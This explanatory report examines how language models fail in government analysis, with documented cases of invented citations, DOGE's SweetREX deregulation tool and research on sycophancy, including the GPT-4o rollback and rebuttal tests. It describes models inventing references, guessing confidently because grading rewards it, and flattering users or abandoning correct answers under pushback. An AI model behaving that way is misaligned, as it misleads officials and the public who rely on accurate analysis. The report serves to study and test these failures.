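# How large language models fail in government analysis, and how they are tested before deployment

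## What do governments ask language models to do, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model, or language model for short, is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text and produces its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, government offices have begun to use them for analytical work, which is work that informs an official decision or document. Examples include evidence reviews, summaries of public comments, contract reviews, briefings and draft rules. Offices want them mainly for speed, since a model can produce twenty pages of competent official prose in a few minutes. However, the prose stays competent even when the content is wrong. Some kinds of error recur, and those with a recognisable cause are called failure modes.

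### The tasks

In an evidence review, officials gather the studies and data on a question and judge what the evidence as a whole supports. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that US Food and Drug Administration staff use a language model for similar work, to support reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for trials on patients) and speed up scientific evaluations. There is less public evidence on briefings. In May 2026, Reuters went through federal records of AI use and found the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services using xAI's chatbot Grok for first drafts of documents, with no detail on what the documents were.

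US agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite public comments and answer the significant ones, and a single proposal can draw thousands of comments, as Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Agencies are now developing tools that sort comments into categories.

Other offices use models to screen large numbers of documents and flag those that meet some test. The Department of Veterans Affairs did this with contracts it might cancel. The most ambitious plan of this kind came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk. The Washington Post obtained DOGE's slides in July 2025, and beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* excerpts its report. DOGE planned to use a tool to review roughly 200,000 federal regulations, and expected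 to cut about 100,000 of them by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. It claimed that the tool had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks.

The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained HUD's copies of the instructions and slides, released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which show how the tool works. For each section of a regulation, the tool fetches the statutes cited as the section's authority and passes their text to a language model, along with more than 8,000 words of instructions built around nine criteria. The model's output fills a spreadsheet row with a YES or NO on whether a statute requires the section and a list of clauses that could be removed. HUD staff mark whether they agree. The tool then drafts the proposed rule, groups public comments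 by argument so that lawyers can choose which arguments the final rule will address, and drafts the final rule.

DOGE advertised time savings of more than 90%. Its slides estimated that analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments would take people about ten hours without the tool and 0.2 hours with it. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" and said the work often took weeks, even on rules that the department wanted out quickly. The documents do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations, and HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions.

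The Department of Transportation wants to use language models to write new rules. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said of the rules, "We want good enough." By the time of the report, the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published. Zerzan also called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two of the administration's technology officials doubted this.

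The best measure of how common these tasks are is the inventory of AI uses that agencies report each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which put the growth over 2024 at 105%. That percentage is based on an early 2024 count of 1,757. The final count was 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, which makes the growth 69%, the same figure given in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of this growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mostly because the agency changed what it reports, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per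 OMB*.

The inventory is a poor guide to analytical work. It covers AI of every kind, including fraud detection and space research, and mixes pilots and retired systems with tools in daily use. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings says DOGE's own uses are also missing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form, so a chatbot that thousands of staff use for many purposes may not have a separate entry for each. Of the roughly 400 entries that name a vendor, Reuters counted 234 that use OpenAI's models (including through Microsoft's Copilot), 33 that use Google or other Alphabet products, and 26 that use Claude.

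Two other figures reflect the use of language models more closely. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies. An OMB official said at a FedScoop event that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot in 2025. The counts also go out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 AI uses in January 2026 and soon afterwards had 139 approved ones, which will enter the next annual inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

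### How a language model produces an answer

A model starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it text, have it predict the next token, and adjust the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They repeat this across trillions of tokens. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but nothing in this stage checks whether a continuation is true. A true statement is more likely to be produced than a false one only to the extent that the training text makes it more predictable.

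Developers then ask people to compare answers and pick the better one, and train the model to give answers like the ones they picked. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. It also rewards whatever the raters like, which can include agreement and a confident tone. Developers give recent models additional training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but few policy questions have such answers. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

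When an official types a question, the model usually also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deploying organisation has written and that comes before the user's text. The tool may also use retrieval, which means it searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. All of this has to fit in the context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. If a document is too long, the tool must either split it or truncate it, which means cutting it off so that the model never sees the rest.

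The model then gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens can follow the words "the statute makes this section": "mandatory", with a score of 2, and "optional", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks "mandatory" 73% of the time and "optional" 27%. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. The program adds the chosen token to the input for the next step, so a single random choice can change the rest of the answer.

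This is why the same question can get different answers on different days. Ascher advises officials to ask more than once and to treat differences between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This is good advice, but agreement between the answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than he suggests, because a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it every time.

### The standards that official analysis must meet

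Whether an output is a failure depends on how it will be used. A loose paraphrase may be acceptable in an email but ruin a regulation. Official analysis has its own standards, all of which predate the current wave of language models.

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court said that to avoid this, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to the choice it made. Judges test that explanation against the record the agency had when it decided. They can strike down a rule solely because the agency ignored a significant comment. The agency sets out its reasons and answers the public's comments in the rule's preamble, which is what a court will examine. At the Transportation demonstration, the presenter described most of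 what goes into the preambles of the department's rules as "word salad", one employee told ProPublica.

British officials work under the Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015 after officials' modelling mistakes contributed to the failure of the West Coast rail franchise award. Under this guidance, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, and analysts should manage and report its uncertainty. Someone other than the analyst must check the work, with more effort when the stakes are higher. Repeatability is difficult with language models because chance affects their output. An office can get close to it by keeping the prompt, documents, settings and exact model version, and by running the task several times.

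Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires US intelligence analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternative explanations and keep their judgements independent of political considerations. It also defines words of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. A language model may write "likely" only because the word is common in documents of that type.

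Put together, these standards yield four kinds of failure:

- **A false statement.** The worst case is fabrication, often called hallucination: the model makes up a statement, a figure or a source and presents it as real. Citations to studies that do not exist are the best-known example.
- **An omission.** A comment summary leaves out the one objection that a court will later ask about. In the Transportation demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one employee remembered it, lacked the text of the rule itself.
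- **A conclusion bent towards the reader.** Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often measure it by the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when the user's view is stated or the user pushes back while the evidence stays the same.
- **A confidence that the evidence does not support.** Language models tend to sound sure of themselves whether or not the answer is right, as Ascher observes, so their tone tells an official very little.

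Some failures are much harder to catch than others. A reviewer can catch a false citation by looking it up. To find an omission, the reviewer has to know what was in the source, which may mean reading everything the model was supposed to save them from reading. Ascher concludes that agencies should not use a model where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft rule fits the holding of one named case, but checking a model's assurance that it fits all relevant precedent is close to doing the research again.

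### Model, tool and office

Suppose SweetREX marks a housing rule for deletion as not required by statute, when a statute does require it. Who or what failed?

If the model had the right statute in its input but misinterpreted it, the model failed. Something like this seems to have happened at HUD, where an employee told the Washington Post, in remarks that The Daily Beast repeated, that the AI had made several errors, including treating regulatory language as outside the statute.

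Alternatively, the right provision may never have reached the model. SweetREX finds statutes through the references in the published regulations, so an outdated reference could cause it to miss the relevant provision, and the model would then wrongly answer NO even if it read the remaining text perfectly. This is a failure of the tool, meaning everything that developers build around a model: the system prompt, the retrieval, the splitting of documents and the output format. Another tool failure is likely on one of the nine criteria, whether a regulation's costs to private parties outweigh its public benefits. The slide on the model's inputs lists statutory texts but nothing about costs or benefits, so the model will answer without a factual record of either.

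The office decides which task to hand over, what result to ask for, how much time reviewers get and how much they must write to disagree. DOGE's instructions to HUD staff made deletion "the default case". Employees who wanted to keep a section against the tool's advice had to write about three to four sentences of reasons, while those who wanted to delete one against its advice had to write only one. A better model would not change these requirements. A government may lawfully prefer fewer rules, and DOGE stressed that agency staff made all the decisions, so favoring deletion is not an error in itself. It becomes a failure when the office presents the outcome as a neutral finding about what the statutes require.

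The office is also responsible for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because it sets the conditions in which people check. At the Transportation Department, the presenter left it to staff to catch invented text. By then, according to ProPublica, the department had lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

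In practice, one failure can involve several layers. A person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop they worried that a model whose prompts hint at deregulation will return deregulatory answers. That failure would combine the model's sycophancy, the hint in the tool's prompt and the office's preference for deregulation. Testers can separate the layers by changing one and keeping the others fixed. If the same model still gets the answer wrong when given the correct statute and a neutrally worded question, a better prompt will probably not fix the problem. If the error disappears, the office does not need to buy a newer model to fix it.

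The distinction also affects what a test can show. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model, or of a tool built on it, before staff use it for real work. Developers mostly test the model alone on questions with known answers. When the answers are prose, they often use a model grader, which is a second language model that scores the first one's output. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. A high score for the model alone does not show whether an agency's retrieval finds the right statute, and even a test of the whole tool does not show whether a hurried lawyer will notice a wrong NO in row 900 of a spreadsheet.

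US federal policy applies its strictest testing requirements to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies classified 445 of their 3,611 AI uses as high-impact. Brookings found 32 uses that had the equivalent label in 2024 but lost it in 2025. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could make the same argument for almost any tool that drafts, sorts or summarises for an official who signs off on the result.

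## Why do models invent sources, and how do the inventions reach official documents?

An invented reference is easier to prove than most other errors a language model makes. Since May 2025, readers have found faulty references, many of them to work that does not exist, in official documents from the United States, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Union. Some of these documents came from government bodies and others from consultants they had hired.

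### How a model writes a reference to nothing

References follow a strict pattern of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. A model is trained on millions of examples of this pattern and learns it well, along with which surnames, title words and journals tend to go with a subject. But a particular article may appear in the training text only once or twice, which is often too little for the model to tell its exact title from others that would fit. If an official asks for a study on why nurses leave their jobs, the model can combine a real journal and real researchers with a title that nobody has used, because each token is likely given the ones before it. The same process produces invented figures, such as the value of a contract when the model was not given the page that states it.

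In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis. Each gave a different title, year and university. The titles were plausible, but every title and year was wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

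False statements in the training text explain some of this. However, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on nothing but true text would still produce falsehoods. Their proof compares writing a true statement with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is true. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let *E* be the number of plausible falsehoods and *V* the number of valid statements. The model counts as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. The result is:

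error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Both ways of misjudging a statement lead to errors when the model writes. If the model judges false statements to be true, it gives them high probabilities and will sometimes write them. If it judges true statements to be false, it gives them too little probability, and the remainder goes mostly to false statements when these far outnumber the true ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the test. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often statements are true, and the first stage of training pushes models towards this, so *δ* should be small.

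Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If the training text does not contain the date, the model can do little better than chance at judging whether a given date is correct, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that error rate and subtracting *V*/*E* gives a bound close to one, which means almost every date the model writes will be wrong.

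For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the share that a model gets wrong after the first stage of training should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them so often. Famous papers are also repeated often, but the specialised studies that officials need are often more like birthdays.

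Researchers disagree about whether fabrication can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, so the practical aim would be to manage and disclose the errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of known answers and a calculator would never fabricate anything if it otherwise said "I don't know". I think the two positions conflict less than the two sides suggest, because "I don't know" also fails to match the truth in Xu's sense but doesn't put an invented source in a footnote.

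### Why grading rewards a guess

After the first stage, developers train the model to be a useful assistant. This training could teach it to admit ignorance, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it often discourages this, because raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. The evidence is mixed, since Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on such preferences reduced fabrication. They attribute the remaining fabrication to the way developers grade models.

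Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained an invention.

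Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 60% chance it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it does not know. At *t* = 0.9 the cost rises to 9 points, which is closer to what an agency would want if one false reference could embarrass it in court.

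In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest adding such rules to existing benchmarks, because separate tests for fabrication rarely make it onto the leaderboards. They also tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. This reduced wrong answers but also lost some right ones, so every model's accuracy fell. When the question stated the scoring rule and the researchers graded by it, the same procedure improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers that they tried.

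The experiment shows how ordinary grading could discourage a developer from adopting a fix that works, but not how often this has happened. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and a developer can choose its models by other scores, whatever the public leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own guidance already ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

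### How researchers measure fabrication

Factuality tests such as SimpleQA use questions with one known answer and measure how often a model is right, is wrong or abstains. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

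The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. Without the double-checking procedure, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points, which means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong. They also scored below zero when the penalty was 9 points, so more than a tenth were wrong even then. These models are from 2025, and their successors may do better. Some of the questions are also obscure (one asks when the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president), so the error rates don't carry over to routine office questions. The results do suggest that telling a model to answer only when it is sure will help somewhat but shouldn't be relied on.

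A more direct test for official work is to ask a model for a literature review and look up every reference. The published rates from such tests are now mostly out of date. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's pointed to no real work. Of the references to real papers, 43% and 24% respectively contained substantive errors. In a 2025 study, GPT-4o invented about one in five of its references, and nearly two thirds were either invented or inaccurate. The studies covered different subjects and may have counted small errors differently, so these results don't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4. GPT-4o invented more references on specialised subjects than on well-known ones, as the argument about rarely repeated facts predicts.

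None of these figures compares the same model with and without web search. An agency needs figures for both, because staff may not notice when a tool has answered without searching. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100% even with search, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those.

Even a low rate of invented references can be too high for a long document. If a tool invents 2% of its references, and the errors are independent, a report with 50 references has a 64% chance of containing at least one invented reference.

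### The documented cases

The evidence that AI caused the errors is much stronger in some cases than in others. Deloitte has admitted using AI in two cases. In 2025, the firm wrote a 237-page report on the welfare system for Australia's employment department. A researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, and refunded part of its fee. The news site iAfrica quotes an email in which the firm told the government that AI tools had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list.

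The other report, 526 pages on health care staffing, cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report drew on invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and named real researchers as authors of work they had never done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, had worked with only three of the six people listed as her co-authors on one such paper. Deloitte Canada said AI had not written the report and had only helped with a small number of citations.

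In both countries, Deloitte said that the corrections did not change its findings. In the Canadian case, this is hard to accept without more explanation. If a conclusion about cost-effectiveness relied on a paper that does not exist, it needs other evidence, and a corrected footnote provides that only if the new source supports the same conclusion.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that AI had introduced false sources into two of its 2025 threat reports, according to iAfrica. Researchers at a German public university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report (about 5%) were incorrect. George describes the errors more cautiously, as references that were AI-generated or otherwise wrong, and says a revised version corrected some of the links. The 26 may therefore include broken links as well as invented sources.

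The US Justice Department's ethics watchdog concluded that two of the department's lawyers had broken conduct rules by misusing AI, and that one of them had made false statements about it to a court. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) reported the findings in November 2026, citing Bloomberg Law.

The Trump administration's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health cited studies that do not exist and misattributed others. According to George, the Washington Post found a marker associated with ChatGPT's citations in dozens of the footnotes. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format those sources, but it can't show that ChatGPT invented the missing studies. The White House acknowledged "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

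South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, went further and withdrew the country's draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026. The draft had been open for public comment for only a few weeks when the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. According to TechCentral, an internal investigation had confirmed that the sources were fictitious, but the minister said only that unverified AI citations were the "most plausible explanation" for them. Reports differ on whether all the journals were real. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* says that they were and that their editors confirmed the articles did not exist, while iAfrica says that some of the journals were fictitious too.

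The clearest example of the legal risk comes from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), although here too the use of AI is inferred. At the end of June 2026, HHS cancelled 53 of 67 grants for preventing teen pregnancy. It then invited applications for new programmes that put more emphasis on fertility tracking and "body literacy". The notices cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three more were not in the journals named. In August, Judge Christopher Cooper issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the new terms while the case continues. The cancelled grants, worth nearly $70 million, stay cancelled for now, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

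Cooper called the errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, although headlines such as The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* present this as fact. He held that the changes were probably arbitrary and capricious, a standard that applies whether or not AI wrote the footnotes. The citations were only part of the problem, as HHS had also given no evidence for insisting on abstinence as the only strategy.

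The Canadian report points to one way that invented sources get into a document. Someone writes a claim first and then asks a model for a source to support it. If no good source exists, the model should say so, but ordinary grading discourages that answer. If it invents a reference instead, the reference is correctly formatted and looks like the real ones around it.

### Three kinds of bad citation

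The errors the judge described in the HHS notices need different checks. The simplest error is a source that does not exist. A program can search for each title in library catalogues and in the registers that give articles their permanent identifiers, and pass any title it cannot find to a person. Those sources may still be real, since old reports and internal papers are often missing from such registers. Finding a title on the open web doesn't prove that the source exists either, because an invented title may appear in the reference list of a real paper. ABP Live cites an estimate that more than 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one possibly invented reference, up from 0.3% in 2024. The check therefore has to find the work itself.

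A source may also be real but misattributed, with the wrong author, journal or year. To catch this, the program has to compare every part of the reference with the official record. Confirming that the journal exists and that the author works in the field isn't enough, because the false references in South Africa and Newfoundland could have passed one or both of those checks. The three HHS articles that were missing from the journals named need a further search by title to find out whether they were published elsewhere.

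The hardest error to catch is a real source that does not support the claim. A search will confirm that the source exists, so someone has to read the relevant part to find the error. Quotations are easier to check because a program can search the source for the exact words. That check would have caught the invented passage attributed to the Australian judgment. People also cite real sources for claims they don't support without using AI. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) says that a June 2025 report to Congress on Covid vaccines cited studies for claims that were not in them, but it gives no evidence that a model was responsible.

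Software that detects AI-written text does not check whether the cited sources exist. If Deloitte Canada's account is right, people wrote the report and AI supplied some of the citations, so even a perfect detector could have judged the text human-written and missed every invented source.

### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

When a tool retrieves real documents and gives their text to the model, the model can copy a reference instead of reconstructing one from memory. This makes invention much less likely, but the model still generates the reference token by token and can get it wrong. In a safer design, the model marks each claim with the number of a retrieved passage, and ordinary software prints the title, author and date from the document store. The tool then can't cite a document that isn't in the store, and its citations will be wrong only if the stored record is wrong or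 the model picks the wrong number.

Most of the remaining errors are of the third kind, where the cited passage is on the right subject but doesn't support the sentence, or supports only a weaker version of it. Some tools use a model grader to compare each claim with the cited passage. This helps people decide which citations to read first, but the grader can make the same mistake as the model it checks. It also can't check a claim against the full article if the store holds only the abstract.

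Retrieval also fails when the search finds nothing useful. The model can then say so or fall back on what it learned in training. The incentive to guess is the same as before, and the argument by Kalai and colleagues explicitly covers models that search. A test of a retrieval tool should therefore include questions whose answers are not in the document store. If the tool confidently answers them anyway and cites the nearest document, its references will all be real, but some of its claims will be unsupported.

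## Why do models tell officials what they want to hear, and how is this measured?

Sycophantic answers are harder to catch than invented references because they depend on who is asking and how. Given the same documents, a model may tell one official that a statute requires annual inspections and tell another that it doesn't, because each hinted at the answer they expected. Both answers can look reasonable, and a reviewer who sees only one can't compare them.

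### How training rewards agreement

In preference training, developers use people's choices between answers to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. In the most common design, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. If people pick the answer that agrees with the user 73% of the time, that answer scores about 1 point higher.

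Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, while a penalty holds it close to its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. If the training reaches its goal exactly, each possible answer ends up with

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

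Suppose an official states a mistaken view, and the original model would agree 20% of the time and correct the official 80% of the time. Both answers earn the same reward, except that agreeing earns a bonus equal to β. The weight of the agreeing answer becomes 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.54, while the weight of the correction stays at 0.8. Dividing 0.54 by the total of 1.34 gives 40%, so training has doubled the rate of agreement. If the developers halve β and keep the same bonus, agreement rises to 65%.

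The effect of the bonus depends heavily on how likely the model was to agree without it. The same bonus that raised agreement from 20% to 40% would raise it from 1% to only 2.7%. A model is therefore easier to push when it is unsure than when it is nearly certain of the right answer, and officials often need help with the specialised questions on which a model is unsure.

Raters may prefer an agreeing answer because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the user's view, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. To see how often this affects the scores, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated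 several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward model has learned.

However, most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model on example conversations that show good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. On all three sycophancy tests, the models' scores after this stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest late increase came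 after preference training, when one model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

This fits the formula, in which a reward can push in either direction but can amplify agreement only if the model already agrees some of the time. It weakens the usual explanation, which blames human raters, because developers choose the example conversations. But the models have only 3 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, and a commercial developer may use very different reward signals. One of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o shows how much a new reward signal can matter.

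### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

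The update had passed OpenAI's tests. Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release.

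An agency could repeat this mistake by running a pilot and asking staff whether they find the tool helpful. A sycophantic tool will do well in such a survey because it tells staff what they want to hear. The case also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so an office that tested ChatGPT in March could have been using a noticeably different model by the end of April.

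### What sycophancy looks like in an office

An official might ask a model whether annual boiler inspections prevent accidents. The model reads the studies and concludes that the evidence that they do is fairly strong. If the official replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the model may withdraw its conclusion, even though the official has offered no new evidence. Researchers have studied this response to pushback more than any other form of sycophancy.

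The official may also steer the answer from the start. "Why have inspections failed to reduce accidents?" is a leading question, and a sycophantic model will list reasons for the failure without checking whether inspections did fail. If the official says they work for a minister who has promised to cut red tape, the model may judge the same studies more harshly. The official may misremember a study as finding no effect, when it did find one, and ask for a paragraph based on that. A model with the study in its context window should point out the error, but it may accept the false premise and write the paragraph.

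In a long conversation, a model may start to treat an earlier assumption as fact, a problem that Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* calls contextual drift. For example, an official might say early on, "Let's assume that compliance costs £200 per home," and forty messages later the draft briefing might state that figure as fact. Nobody has asked the model to defend the figure, and a reviewer who receives only the briefing won't know that it began as an assumption.

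An official may legitimately ask for the best case for a policy that ministers have already chosen, and the model should write it. One-sided writing is sycophantic when the official wants an assessment and gets advocacy instead. Ascher notes that models will produce weak but arguable points when users direct them to, even if only by implication, so the official may not realise whether they asked for an assessment or advocacy.

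### Rebuttal tests and the flip rate

Researchers measure how easily a model changes its answers under pressure by asking it questions with known answers, disputing its responses and recording whether they change. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematical and medical questions on ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used four rebuttals of increasing strength. The weakest simply contradicted the model, and the others successively added a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation.

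According to United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, the models changed their answers in 58% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Only the changes from right to wrong are clearly failures. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the combined rate because it counts sensible corrections and unjustified reversals together. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

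Two of the findings from Fanous and colleagues should still worry an office. Once a model had given in, it kept to the user's position in 78.5% of later exchanges. Rebuttals with an invented citation also caused the most changes from right to wrong answers. If an official pastes in a colleague's draft that contains a fabricated reference, the model could abandon a correct answer.

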